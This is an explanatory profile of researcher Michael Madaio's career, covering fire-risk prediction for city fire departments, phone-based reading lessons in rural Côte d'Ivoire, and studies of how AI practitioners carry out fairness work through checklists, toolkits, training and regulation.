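# Michael Madaio: career and research on how AI teams do fairness work

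## Career, and early research on fire inspections and children's reading

Michael Madaio is a Senior Research Scientist at Google Research. He studies how the people who build AI systems try to make those systems fair, and what helps or stops them. His field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems to suit their users.

He studies practitioners, the people whose job is to build, design, test or manage AI systems, such as engineers, designers and product managers. Responsible AI is the industry's name for work meant to foresee and reduce the harm AI systems do to people. A fairness-related harm is harm from an AI system that affects some groups more than others.

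### From the classroom to Google

Madaio took a bachelor's degree in English literature and a master's in education at the University of Maryland, College Park, and taught at a public high school near Washington, D.C., according to Siebel Scholars, an award programme for graduate students. In a podcast interview, Radical AI's *Checklists and Principles and Values, Oh My!* (2020), he said he turned towards research in about 2012, when his pupils were bringing more and more technology to school. He wanted to use it to teach better, and he expected graduate school to lead to a job at a technology company or in a school system. But other questions kept coming up, such as whether students would want these systems at all, even if they raised test scores, and whether the systems would help some students more than others. He had read Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who argued that learners should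 take an active part in their education, and he found that some of his courses treated technology as a way to deliver content to learners.

He then did a master's in digital media at Georgia Tech and a doctorate in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, where a federally funded programme in education research supported him. As a doctoral student, he interned at the United Nations Institute on Computing and Society and with FATE, Microsoft Research's group on Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics in AI. According to Microsoft Research, Fernando Diaz, Kate Crawford and Hanna Wallach founded the group in New York. Madaio later returned to FATE as a postdoctoral researcher.

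Sources differ on the date of the doctorate. *Michael A. Madaio*, an online bibliography of computer science papers, lists the thesis under 2021, but AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2020), posted that October, introduces him as Dr Madaio and a FATE postdoc, so he must have finished in 2020. His Google Research staff profile, *Michael Madaio*, gives no starting year but includes a 2023 conference paper, which suggests that he joined Google between late 2020 and 2023.

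| Stage | Dates | Main collaborators | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland; high school teaching | Teaching around 2012 | | English and education degrees |
| Georgia Tech; Atlanta fellowship | Until about 2015 | Shang-Tse Chen, Duen Horng Chau, Bistra Dilkina, Matthew Hinds-Aldrich | Firebird, a fire-risk model |
| Carnegie Mellon | About 2015 to 2020 | Amy Ogan, Justine Cassell, Kaja Jasińska, Fabrice Tanoh | Peer tutoring; Pittsburgh fire-risk model; reading lessons by phone |
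| Microsoft Research (FATE) | Intern in 2019, postdoc by October 2020 | Hanna Wallach, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Luke Stark | Fairness checklist |
| Google Research | By about 2023 to the present | Lauren Wilcox, Qiaosi Wang, Shivani Kapania | How practitioners do responsible AI work |

### Predicting fires in Atlanta

Between his master's and his doctorate, Madaio joined a Data Science for Social Good fellowship that worked with the Atlanta Fire Rescue Department. The department inspected 2,573 commercial properties a year and knew it was missing others. Each month its inspectors received a list of the places they had visited in the same month the year before. New businesses got onto the list mostly when an inspector happened to notice them on the way to another job. *Firebird* (2016), by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, describes the system the fellowship team built in response.

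The team first looked for the missing properties by joining eight datasets, including fire incidents, inspection permits, land records, business licences and a commercial real-estate database. Matching the records was slow because Atlanta's departments had no common identification number for a building, so the team used map coordinates, corrected addresses and approximate comparison of business names. They found 19,397 more properties of the kinds that the city already inspected, and cut the list to a more manageable 6,096. The fire code requires inspections of motor repair shops, for example, but only 186 of the city's 507 were on the annual list.

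Adding 6,096 inspections would have more than tripled the department's workload, so the team built a model to rank properties by risk. It used 58 variables for each of 8,223 properties. The team trained it on fires from July 2011 to March 2014 and tested whether it could identify the properties that had fires in the following twelve months. The best version predicted 71.36% of the fires, but it also flagged 20% of the properties that had no fire. A second version was nearly as accurate, and its strongest predictors were floor size, land area and number of units.

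How often a flag is correct depends on how common fires are, as well as on these two percentages. About 6% of the properties in the dataset had a fire, or roughly 493 of the 8,223. Catching 71.36% of those gives 352 correct flags, and flagging a fifth of the 7,730 properties without a fire gives 1,546 mistaken ones. Fewer than one flag in five is therefore correct, but that is about three times the hit rate of choosing properties at random. The 6% covers several years of fires, so the share for a single year would be lower. If, for illustration, 2% of properties had a fire in a year, about one flag in fifteen would be correct.

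Madaio and his co-authors accepted this trade-off because a missed fire can kill people, while a needless inspection takes an afternoon. They added that a wrongly flagged building resembles the ones that did burn and may burn later. The department began with a much shorter list of 69 properties, which had scored 6 or higher when the team converted the model's output to a scale of 1 to 10. Inspectors were assigned all 69 and found that 27 had permits requiring re-inspection, 13 needed new permits, 15 had recently gone out of business and the rest required no permit. They recorded 48 violations of the fire code.

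*Firebird* has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the 48 violations are more than the same inspectors would have found at 69 properties picked in the old way. A later experiment in Washington, D.C., with a different model, gives some reason for doubt. The Lab @ DC's *Can predictive models find apartments and businesses at risk of fires?* reports a randomised test in which inspectors received lists of buildings from the riskiest tier, about 1,500 in all. The model did predict fires, but inspectors with the lists found no more violations than usual, probably because violations are common in all kinds of commercial buildings and inspectors often aren't allowed to enter the places where fires start, such as apartment kitchens. Only a broader comparison, between the riskier and safer halves of the buildings, found more violations in the riskier ones.

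In *Firebird*, Madaio and colleagues attribute the model's limits mainly to local politics, organisational inertia and existing policy, rather than to machine learning. City departments did not routinely share their data, so a business could close without the fire department hearing of it, as happened with the 15 defunct businesses among the 69. The list of properties would go out of date unless someone repeated the matching regularly. The team's interactive map was not part of the inspectors' normal routine, and the inspectors had no clear incentive to do more inspections in a month. The inspection rules applied mainly to commercial buildings, while most of Atlanta's fires broke out in homes.

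### The Pittsburgh model, and a question about data

At Carnegie Mellon, Madaio led a follow-up with the Pittsburgh Bureau of Fire and the city's Department of Innovation and Performance. Bhavkaran Singh was the first author of the main paper, *A Dynamic Pipeline for Spatio-Temporal Fire Risk Prediction* (2018), which Jessica Lee presented. The new model covered all 20,636 commercial properties in the city and used data that changed over time. It had a kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.17 for the best earlier model. Kappa measures how far predictions agree with outcomes beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.

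The bureau ran the model every week on its server and fed the scores into a map that city staff already had open for other purposes, which addressed one of the obstacles from Atlanta. Madaio told Route Fifty, in *How AI helps predict fire risk* (2020), that the team did not want to replace the inspectors' decisions and that the scores should be "just another tool in their toolkit."

*CMU Model Is Nation's Best Fire Predictor* (Barsotti, 2018), a university news story, was less restrained. It reported that 50 of the 57 properties with the highest risk had a fire incident "of some type" within a year, a category wider than building fires. The story appeared in June 2018, four months after the February launch that Route Fifty reports, so the figure cannot rest on a full year of live use. The results for building fires were more modest. In the first five weeks, 23% of them occurred in properties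 that the model rated medium or high risk. The project's later update, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Fire Risk Analysis*, puts the share at 14 of 45 incidents, or 31%, and compares this with a "base rate" of 0.20% for fire incidents in the city. These numbers are not comparable, because the first is a share of fires and the second is a rate of fires. A useful comparison would need the share of all properties rated medium or high risk, which the university did not give. The 31% would be an excellent result if that share were 3%, but a poor one if it were 25%.

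Madaio has said that he began to think about fairness in data during the fire projects. He told Radical AI that fire officials in both cities had worried that wealthier communities had fuller records. A model would then be more accurate in those places and could direct more of the service to them. He gave the example of the real-estate database in Atlanta. Its data on features such as sprinklers improved predictions, but it covered only some properties, which he suspected were more often in richer areas.

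The 2016 paper *Firebird* shows that the gaps were large. The model used 8,223 of more than 20,000 commercial properties, and the team could attach risk scores to only 5,022 of the 8,669 on the combined inspection list. The paper describes this as a shortfall in coverage and does not test whether the missing properties were in poorer neighbourhoods, so the unfairness remains a reasonable suspicion. Madaio said in 2020 that he wished he had been more sceptical of "data science for social good" from the start and had read more widely in philosophy and sociology.

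### Peer tutors and reading lessons by phone

Madaio's doctoral work was mainly in education. With Justine Cassell and Amy Ogan, he studied rapport between students who tutor each other, and published on the subject from 2016 to 2018. A student who tells a partner "I think you just got mixed up" is hedging, which means softening a correction so that the partner does not lose face. A 2017 paper found that the tutors who hedged for this purpose were the confident ones. In other papers, Madaio and his colleagues tried to predict rapport from patterns in the pairs' behavior and to build some of the same social skill into a virtual tutor.

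His research then moved from pairs of students to whole families. In Côte d'Ivoire, primary school enrolment had reached 90.3% by 2018, but only 58.4% of people aged 15 to 24 could read (Jasińska and Guei, 2022, *Ivory Coast*). Many children in rural areas miss lessons to work on family cocoa farms. More than half the population did not use mobile internet, which ruled out most educational software, but basic mobile phones were almost everywhere. Madaio worked with Ogan, Kaja Jasińska, Fabrice Tanoh and others on Allô Alphabet, a system for those phones that teaches beginners to read in French.

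The lessons use interactive voice response, the technology behind telephone menus. A child or parent dials a number, and the system hangs up and calls back so that the family pays nothing for the call. A recorded voice gives an instruction or a question, and the child answers on the keypad. In one exercise, the child gives the letter that makes the sound /s/. In another, the child presses 1 if the French words *coin* and *pain* rhyme and 2 if they don't. The voice gives feedback on the answer, and text messages can show the written form of a syllable the child has heard. These exercises train children to hear the separate sounds in words and connect them to letters. Parents can follow a child's progress through their own voice menu, which doesn't require reading. The system also adapts to the learner and draws on the sounds of local languages, according to *Allô Alphabet*, a project page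 from OISE, the University of Toronto's education institute.

All this depends on help from someone at home, and many of the adults could not read French. Before designing the part for parents, Madaio, Tanoh and colleagues interviewed parents in several rural regions about what they believed about their children's learning French and what they wanted from it (*Everyone Brings Their Grain of Salt*, 2019). Prominent themes included trust, collaboration and the need for a design that fitted local culture.

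Madaio, Kamath and colleagues then gave the system to 38 families in one village for five weeks, and combined the call records with observations and interviews (*You give a little of yourself*, 2019). They wanted to learn how adults with little literacy could support a child's lessons, and found that the support seldom came from one parent alone. Different relatives helped in different ways, so a child learned through a network of go-betweens. Software designed for a single literate parent would therefore miss most of the help a child gets.

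In a longer study, *Collective Support and Independent Learning with a Voice-Based Literacy Technology*, Madaio, Ogan and colleagues (2020) tested whether such arrangements lasted. They placed the system in eight rural communities for four months, and interviewed and observed 37 families. The networks of helpers appeared again, but over time families moved from explicit help with the lessons to more implicit support, as the children learned to work more independently. Families also valued the lessons for building skill with digital technology, which they saw as worth learning in itself.

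Both studies describe how families used the lessons, not whether the lessons made children better readers. A randomised trial with 1,200 fifth-graders in the Adzopé region was meant to test that in the 2020–21 school year. OISE still describes the impact evaluation as under way, so Allô Alphabet can't yet be credited with an effect on reading.

The work became Madaio's thesis, *Understanding and Scaffolding Family Literacy with Voice-Based Technology in Rural Côte d'Ivoire*. Before finishing it, he also began publishing on equity in educational AI and spent the summer of 2019 at Microsoft, working with practitioners on a fairness checklist.

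## The case that fairness tools depend on the organisation using them

In Atlanta, Madaio had seen local routines and weak incentives limit what a fire department could do with a working model. At Microsoft in 2019, he met a similar problem with fairness tools. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Luke Stark, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach noted that companies and governments had published at least 84 sets of principles for ethical AI, and that some had added checklists to help engineers apply them. They argued that such a tool helps only if the organisation gives people time to use it, authority to act on what they find and a reason to do so. Wallach and Vaughan also worked with him on two studies that developed the argument, in 2022 and 2024.

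### The 2020 fairness checklist

Checklists had a mixed history in other fields. Airline crews in the 1980s skipped or combined items that they thought another check covered, and a series of crashes followed. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them. Surgeons at first refused to use theirs. Few existing AI checklists had involved their intended users, so Madaio and colleagues chose co-design, in which future users help design the tool.

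The researchers recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including 15 product or program managers and 13 data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The study began with 14 interviews about how people dealt with fairness at work and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the authors and some of their Microsoft colleagues drafted a first version. Then 38 practitioners went through the draft item by item in 27 workshops, held in two rounds. They stuck notes beside items they wanted to change and put coloured dots on those their own team would find easy or hard. Between the rounds, the researchers revised the list and drew storyboards of teams using it well and badly for the second group to criticise.

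Most fairness work was informal. An engineer would notice something that looked unfair and mention it to whoever sat nearby. People who kept raising such problems suffered socially. One described being "the annoying squeaky wheel", and others feared it would hurt their chances of promotion. Another said, "I get paid to go fast." Madaio told Radical AI that the people who spoke up were often from marginalised groups and felt that their employers treated them as tokens.

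This is why the authors saw a checklist as support for lone advocates. If a team has to discuss possible harms before every design review, the person who raises one is following procedure rather than holding up colleagues. Participants had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users. Once their company had an accessibility checklist, one person's objection was enough to start a review, and teams eventually delayed releases. Nurses also felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

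The finished *AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio and colleagues, covers six stages of a system's lifecycle. It ties each stage to meetings that teams already hold, because participants insisted that busy teams would drop a separate process.

| Stage | When to use it | Main tasks for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | First planning meetings; product approval | Describe the system's purpose and whom it will affect; consider whether it should exist and who will gain or lose power |
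| Define | Specification and design reviews | Define the system's architecture, datasets and fairness criteria, and decide how much deviation from the criteria is acceptable |
| Prototype | Code reviews; go/no-go discussions | Document the data and the system; test against the criteria; try the system with varied users |
| Build | The same meetings, plus release reviews | Repeat the tests on the version meant for release |
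| Launch | Review before release | Take part in public benchmarks; prepare to handle complaints and to withdraw the system |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Watch for unexpected users, unmet criteria and changes in social norms |

During the first four stages, teams also seek the views of affected groups, subject experts and colleagues. At twelve points in the list, the team should consider abandoning development if it can't fix a problem. The authors warn at the outset that completing the list does not guarantee fairness, and they expect each team to add, change and remove items.

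Participants wanted this freedom to customise, along with worked examples and visible backing from management. One product manager imagined a vice-president reviewing a red, yellow or green fairness rating for every manager each quarter. Consulting affected groups and monitoring fairness after release looked like the hardest items. Teams already tracked revenue and speed after release, but not fairness, even when they had checked for it beforehand.

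Their main fear was that a checklist would make fairness look like a matter of compliance. Some remembered security checklists that had left teams feeling safe when they weren't. Others expected managers to game any numerical target. The checklist therefore contains no thresholds, and each team sets its own, but a team in a hurry can still cheat by choosing criteria that its product already meets.

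Madaio and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the participants were probably keener on fairness than most of their coworkers. A checklist that helps a lone fairness advocate may do little for a team with no advocate. None of the participants' teams had used this checklist yet, so they could only describe what they thought a checklist would do. The researchers planned to run pilot studies next.

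### Measuring performance group by group

The checklist includes testing a system against fairness criteria. This is usually done through disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring performance separately for each group of people as well as on average. Suppose a speech recogniser makes errors 8% of the time for 90% of its users and 28% of the time for the rest. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28% = 10%, which hides the gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups.

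Managers who judge a team on the average also give it good reason to work on the people it already serves well. Cutting the larger group's error rate by one point lowers the average by 0.9 points. The smaller group's rate would have to fall by nine points to have the same effect.

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) examines how teams plan a fairness evaluation. The study involved 33 practitioners from ten teams at three companies, and seven of the teams completed it. The researchers first interviewed a manager from each team, then led two 90-minute workshops in which the team chose what to measure, for which groups and with what data. The workshops were two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged teams to carry on planning in between, but none of the teams had discussed the subject again by the second workshop. This supports the claim about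 time better than any of the interviews do.

Teams found it hard to choose a metric. One team made software that suggests text as people type, and usually judged it by how often users accepted a suggestion. A difference in acceptance rates between groups would not show whether the suggestions had served anyone badly. Another team built fraud detection for money-transfer companies. Government auditors wanted a strict model, but the companies wanted one that flagged fewer of their clients, and the team let the companies decide. The people whose payments the system might wrongly block took no part in the discussion.

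Practitioners wanted to consult the people affected, or experts who knew them, when choosing groups, but few teams had a way to do so. They relied on their own experience instead, although AI team members tend to resemble one another more than they resemble the public. Privacy rules also stopped teams from collecting users' race, age or gender, so several considered asking fellow employees to volunteer theirs. One participant pointed out that this would produce a test set of "people who type like us".

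No team could test for everyone, and Madaio and colleagues found that the ways teams set priorities could deepen existing inequities:

- Some ranked harms by severity multiplied by the number of people affected, which favours large groups over small ones that may be worse off.
- Others began with gaps that were easy to close, such as poor performance on British English, whose speakers are hardly a neglected group.
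- Some thought about which failures might go viral, which favours people with an audience on social media.
- Almost every team worked for a company that released products in order of market value. One manager observed that if a productivity tool reaches speakers of a low-priority language two years late, they fall further behind.

The other obstacle was money, because managers wanted evidence of unequal performance before they would pay for the evaluation that would have produced it. Software does not solve this problem. Madaio helped maintain Fairlearn, an open-source library that calculates a model's performance for each group and offers methods for reducing the gaps, but it is useful only once a team has the demographic data and has decided which groups to compare.

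Six of the seven teams that finished worked on language technology, and all had volunteered. The workshops also ended at the planning stage, so the study can't show which groups the teams later neglected. It does show that people who cared about fairness and had researchers helping them still put commercial priorities first when they had to choose.

### The work of adapting a checklist

Teams were told to customise the 2020 checklist, but not who should do it or how. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* with 13 practitioners from seven organisations. Each spent about an hour adapting the checklist to their own work while thinking aloud, and drew a storyboard of how their team would do the same. Only three had used this checklist before, so most of the results concern what people expected to do.

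The authors call this articulation work, a term from the sociology of work for the often unnoticed effort of fitting a general plan to a particular job and coordinating the people involved. For the checklist, it began with a meeting to decide which items to keep, change or drop. A health team, for instance, would add US patient privacy rules. Someone then had to fit the items into the team's project software and existing reviews. One participant wanted to add them to the privacy review because colleagues were tired of new procedures. Each item also had to become a task with an owner, a deadline and a priority.

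That last step was often the hardest. One participant loved the item about who gains and who loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

The effort had some value in itself. A participant from a health consultancy, who had used a different ethics checklist, said early discussions gave the team a shorthand. When someone later asked why a model included race, the team could point to its earlier decision to measure differences between groups. Others thought the process would teach engineers to notice harms, even if nobody looked at the finished list again.

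But nobody was clearly responsible for the work. Participants generally expected product managers to adapt the checklist, since they already handled legal compliance, yet many managers had no training in fairness. Participants were even less sure who could judge whether a team had completed an item properly, or who could stop a project that failed. The 2020 checklist also lists abandoning development as an option twelve times without specifying who may choose it. One participant described executives who cared about responsible AI, middle managers who cared about performance figures, and young data scientists who wanted to top the leaderboard.

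The checklist's six stages suit a team that gathers its own data and trains its own model. In 2024, Madaio and colleagues warned that teams building on large models trained elsewhere might be unable to follow the stages in order or find out what data the models were trained on. Building AI products this way is now common, and Farsight, a tool Madaio helped build after the checklist, is meant for people who do it. More of the articulation work now falls on those who adapt a general model to medicine or finance, though they control less of the system.

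### The case against checklists and toolkits

A checklist could leave the lone advocate worse off. When a colleague says that a product is unfair, the team can reply that it has completed the process instead of treating the question as open, and the company can show the paperwork to customers and regulators. If the people filling in the checklist have a deadline and their managers want a release, they will probably just fill in every box. One participant in the 2024 study said that their team's ethics checklist works for people who discuss ethics in good faith, but admitted to having no idea how to get a company to do that.

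Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies. Many described fairness as a social as well as a technical problem and recommended involving the people affected, but most of the help they provided was for individual data scientists and engineers working on models. One toolkit called for "power-aware" engagement with communities but gave no method for it. Several relied on personal reflection or team discussion to bring about change, although a data scientist who recognises a harm may not have the authority to prevent it.

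On this view, a toolkit turns a question of power into a technical task. When a landlord wants to use facial recognition on tenants, for example, the two sides have opposed interests. A fairness toolkit can reduce their dispute to a question about equal error rates, which an engineer can answer without consulting a tenant. Wong and colleagues argue that practitioners may stop seeing problems outside the toolkit as ethical problems, and that the format encourages companies to add an exercise without changing their business model. Only one of the 27 toolkits offered resources for organising workers to gain a say in such decisions.

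The analysis covers the toolkits and their documentation, not people using them, so it can't show that toolkits keep teams from taking other kinds of action. A team might use a narrow statistical tool as one part of a wider process. Fairlearn was one of the 27 toolkits, and its maintainers later added guidance on social context and on whether a metric captures what people mean by fairness. Wong and colleagues would keep toolkits but recommend adding help with finding affected groups, mapping who holds power in an organisation and acting collectively, through unions if necessary.

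The 2020 checklist partly addresses this criticism. It prompts teams to ask whether a system should exist and whether the people affected would prefer that it didn't. It contains almost no yes-or-no questions, and Madaio and his co-authors modelled its purpose on structural engineering, where checklists are used to make sure that the right people have talked to each other. But a good question can still go to people who can't act on the answer, as the participant who liked the question about power foresaw.

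Madaio accepts much of the case against fairness tools. He told Radical AI that even the name "checklist" may encourage people to think that a product is fine once every box is ticked, which he called almost certainly untrue. He hoped that large technology companies would slow down and seek outside views, but doubted that firms driven by profit would do so unprompted. He looked instead to regulators, perhaps on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration, and to pressure from journalists, the public and employees who refuse to build certain products. He also wanted affected people to be able to reject a system, and teams to have an accepted way of cancelling one. Only the company or the law can grant these powers, though a checklist can remind the company of them.

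### Whether the tools change what teams build

None of the three studies compares teams that used a tool with similar teams that didn't, or supportive organisations with unsupportive ones. They show why a tool might fail without organisational support, but not how much it helps when that support exists.

For *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) found 243 responsible AI tools in late 2022 and chose 27 for close study, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample. They analysed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of those tools. Most tested usability, meaning how easily people could use the tool, in small studies under laboratory conditions. Few tested effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool changed how teams built AI or what they released. In three publications, the developers reported on their own experience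 with the tool. For seven of the 27 tools, the researchers found no sign of use.

A fairness tool can do very well in usability tests and still change nothing. A data scientist may correctly identify a gap on a fairness chart in a laboratory, then find the same gap at work, report it and still see the product released on schedule. Laboratory studies leave out the manager, the deadline and the customer, which the 2020 and 2022 studies found to be decisive.

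The review covers only public documents, so companies may hold better evidence that they haven't released. Its search ended in December 2022, before the current generation of AI products. Within those limits, it suggests that the field at the time had good reasons to think its tools were usable but little evidence that they made AI fairer.

Berman and colleagues point to education, where the US government runs a clearinghouse that judges the quality of studies of new curricula and teaching methods. An equivalent test of the fairness checklist would assign it at random to some product teams and not others, then compare the gaps between demographic groups in the products they released. This would be difficult because both the software tools and the teams using them change during a trial. Measuring the outcome would also require a disaggregated evaluation, and many of the teams in the 2022 study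 lacked the demographic data to run one.

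## The case that responsible AI is learned at work and limited by business

A checklist can prompt a team to ask whom a product might harm, but someone on the team has to know enough to answer. At Google, Madaio, a former teacher trained in the learning sciences, began studying how practitioners acquire that knowledge. The studies he has published there with colleagues support the view that practitioners learn to foresee harm mostly on the job and from each other, and that business needs determine how much of that learning they can act on.

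### How practitioners learn to foresee harm

For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 40 people from 16 organisations. Sixteen were practitioners at four technology companies who had some experience of responsible AI, such as testing models for fairness. The other 24 had created training or learning materials for practitioners. The paper calls them educators, though many were engineers or managers who taught as a side project.

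Few participants had studied ethics in a computer science course. Some had learned about it in earlier jobs, in medical ethics or in data privacy for a city government. Most had picked it up at work by searching company pages, research papers, books on algorithmic bias and Twitter. What they found depended on what they already knew. One educator said that a newcomer might not know to search for "responsible AI", since the company had earlier used the word "fairness". Others worried that they couldn't tell which sources were reliable.

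Practitioners also learned from other people. A product manager first thought about responsible AI when artists protested that Lensa, an app that makes portraits of its users, had used their work without consent. Practitioners ran reading groups and chat channels, and anyone who knew slightly more than their colleagues ended up teaching them. One had to explain to a company's founders why a model's output was racist. This kind of learning depends heavily on the people around the learner. A dismissive team lead can stop it, and people who choose mentors who share their values may never hear a serious objection to how they work.

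Formal training focused on what engineers could calculate. Courses commonly taught disaggregated evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. One educator asked learners to reproduce a method for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. The educator feared learners would conclude that "we can solve gender bias by just doing some linear algebra", but suspected that without the exercise they wouldn't care at all. Other courses taught company procedure. At one company, employees said they had heard of its AI principles but couldn't name any.

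Participants wanted help with the work around the calculation: recognising a harm early in the design, building a relationship with a community, starting a conversation with sceptical colleagues and taking a concern to a manager. Educators thought that people learned social questions best by discussing them in small live groups. But employers wanted training for large numbers of staff, so educators made self-study courses and considered five-minute videos. Some educators lost their teams in reorganisations. Learners were in a hurry too, and some asked only what they had to do to satisfy the company's AI review.

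Madaio and colleagues did not analyse the training materials, partly because companies restrict access to them, so their account of what the courses omit comes from people who made or took the courses. They also did not test what anyone had learned. Every practitioner they interviewed already had experience with responsible AI, so the study leaves out colleagues who had never looked into it.

In a follow-up on learning between colleagues, *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) held workshops with 21 responsible AI educators in industry. They found that colleagues learn from each other during the work itself, when a team reflects on a product's possible effects or works out together what a principle requires. Existing training did little to support such exchanges. If they are right, a company that replaces team discussions with an online module loses some of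 this learning. However, the participants were educators and had a professional reason to value teaching.

Companies can build discussion into a course. In *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners*, Stoyanovich, Kreis de Paula and colleagues (2025) describe workshops they ran at Meta based on interactive case studies. Participants reported that they understood the principles better and felt more motivated to apply them. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the training changed any product.

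Teaching colleagues also takes time that employers often don't recognise. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) interviewed or held workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, a study Madaio began at Microsoft. Different professions measured fairness in incompatible ways, and some participants took on the job of translating between them. One machine-learning engineer used their spare time to write teaching materials for teammates. Where fairness work had no budget, people "piggybacked" on something the company already required, such as a privacy assessment, although they worried that this compromised the work.

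For some AI harms, there is no established rule to teach practitioners. In a 2025 study, Madaio and his co-authors interviewed 25 practitioners about AI's effects on disabled people. They concluded that AI can harm disabled users in ways that existing accessibility categories don't cover. A team may therefore follow its accessibility procedure correctly and still miss these harms.

### Farsight: prompting people to think about harm

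Farsight brings some of this learning into the software where people build AI applications. When a developer writes a prompt (the instructions for a language model), Farsight finds news reports of incidents involving similar applications. It also uses a language model to suggest how the application might be used, who might be affected by each use and what harms they might suffer. The developer can edit these suggestions and add others. For example, someone prototyping an application that marks essays might be thinking only of teachers until Farsight suggests that pupils writing in a second language could receive unfairly low marks.

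Zijie Wang, Madaio and their co-authors designed Farsight with ten practitioners, then tested it with 42 people who build AI prototypes. After using it, participants were better at identifying a prompt's possible harms on their own, and they found Farsight more useful and usable than existing resources. The improvement is stronger evidence than a usability test alone would provide, because it involves a skill people can use without the tool. It doesn't show that participants kept the skill or changed what they built.

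Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) caution in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for tests of tools such as Farsight, so the results may not apply to their colleagues. In 2023 Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. The data scientists largely ignored the templates and training that a governance team had prepared. One filled in the part of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. Another team completed its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

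The researchers then built a system that writes short stories about severe and surprising harms from the kind of product a practitioner works on. They tested it with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not responsible AI advocates. Those who read these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. So indifferent people can become interested, at least during a study session. It is harder to say whether they would stay interested with a deadline approaching.

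### Settling for good enough

For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on machine-learning fairness from universities and industry, using recommender systems as a case study. They identified three constraints on fairness evaluation in companies: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need for buy-in from others. These constraints lead to "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a satisfactory option instead of holding out for the best one. They call this process pragmatic fairness.

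Suppose a music service wants to know whether it recommends artists fairly. Listeners, musicians and the company want different things from the recommendations. A thorough evaluation would compare artists by gender, country and language, and ask musicians what they consider fair. But the fairness specialist has gender data for only part of the catalogue and no contact with musicians, and the product manager will allow only two weeks. The specialist compares men and women in one country and reports the gap. This leaves most of the question unanswered, but the company now knows about one inequality it would otherwise have missed.

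Getting buy-in is a large part of responsible AI work. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 responsible AI advocates and identified 14 communication strategies they use to overcome obstacles. Advocates would need fewer of these strategies if they had the authority to delay a release.

Researchers with no connection to Madaio's group have found similar limits. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), all from the University of Calgary, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Fairness often got lower priority than model performance, deadlines and unfinished features. Participants also had gaps in their knowledge, and some at first confused fairness with accuracy, so the study supports both halves of the position.

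### Whether law matters more than education

A sceptic could accept all this and still think Madaio puts too much weight on learning. People learn what their jobs require, so they might learn faster from a legal duty than from a workshop. The best evidence for this view comes from US lenders, who have had a duty not to discriminate for about 50 years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside suppliers and regulators in US finance.

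Every interviewee at an institution covered by these laws described a dedicated fair-lending unit. Lenders typically rate each model by risk and test the riskiest most thoroughly. They check input variables for characteristics such as race and for close substitutes, and some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. They also test high-risk models for disparate impact, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. Outside finance, fairness advocates may have to argue for even one of these steps.

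Black and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to supervision. The agency that enforces US employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints from workers. Financial regulators can routinely examine lenders without a complaint and direct them to correct weaknesses. A written duty alone seems to achieve less. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and report that companies in regulated fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement without providing the support or expertise to do it.

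But lenders varied widely in how they tested for discrimination and how they searched for less discriminatory models. The law ensured that someone was responsible for this work, but its quality depended largely on that person's judgement and the lender's commercial interests. Lending is a relatively easy case, because the law lists the protected groups and a loan decision has a clear outcome. Someone building a chatbot for patients has to imagine the harms before testing for them. Education therefore seems to matter more than law when nobody has yet worked out what to test, and less when the harm is well known.

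Since the interviews, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for disparate impact from its main rule on equal credit, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute as prohibiting disparate impact. This may create a natural experiment, because lenders still have experienced staff and established methods. If they cut back their testing anyway, it would suggest that regulatory pressure, more than expertise, had sustained the programmes.

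### Whether there is a gap between principles and practice

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that responsible AI principles are not complete before people apply them, because people work out what a principle means while dealing with a particular dataset or user. They also argue that people's profession and institution affect which problems they recognise as ethical at all. They therefore question an assumption behind much of this research, that responsible AI is a set of principles that companies fail to put into practice because of poor training or bad incentives.

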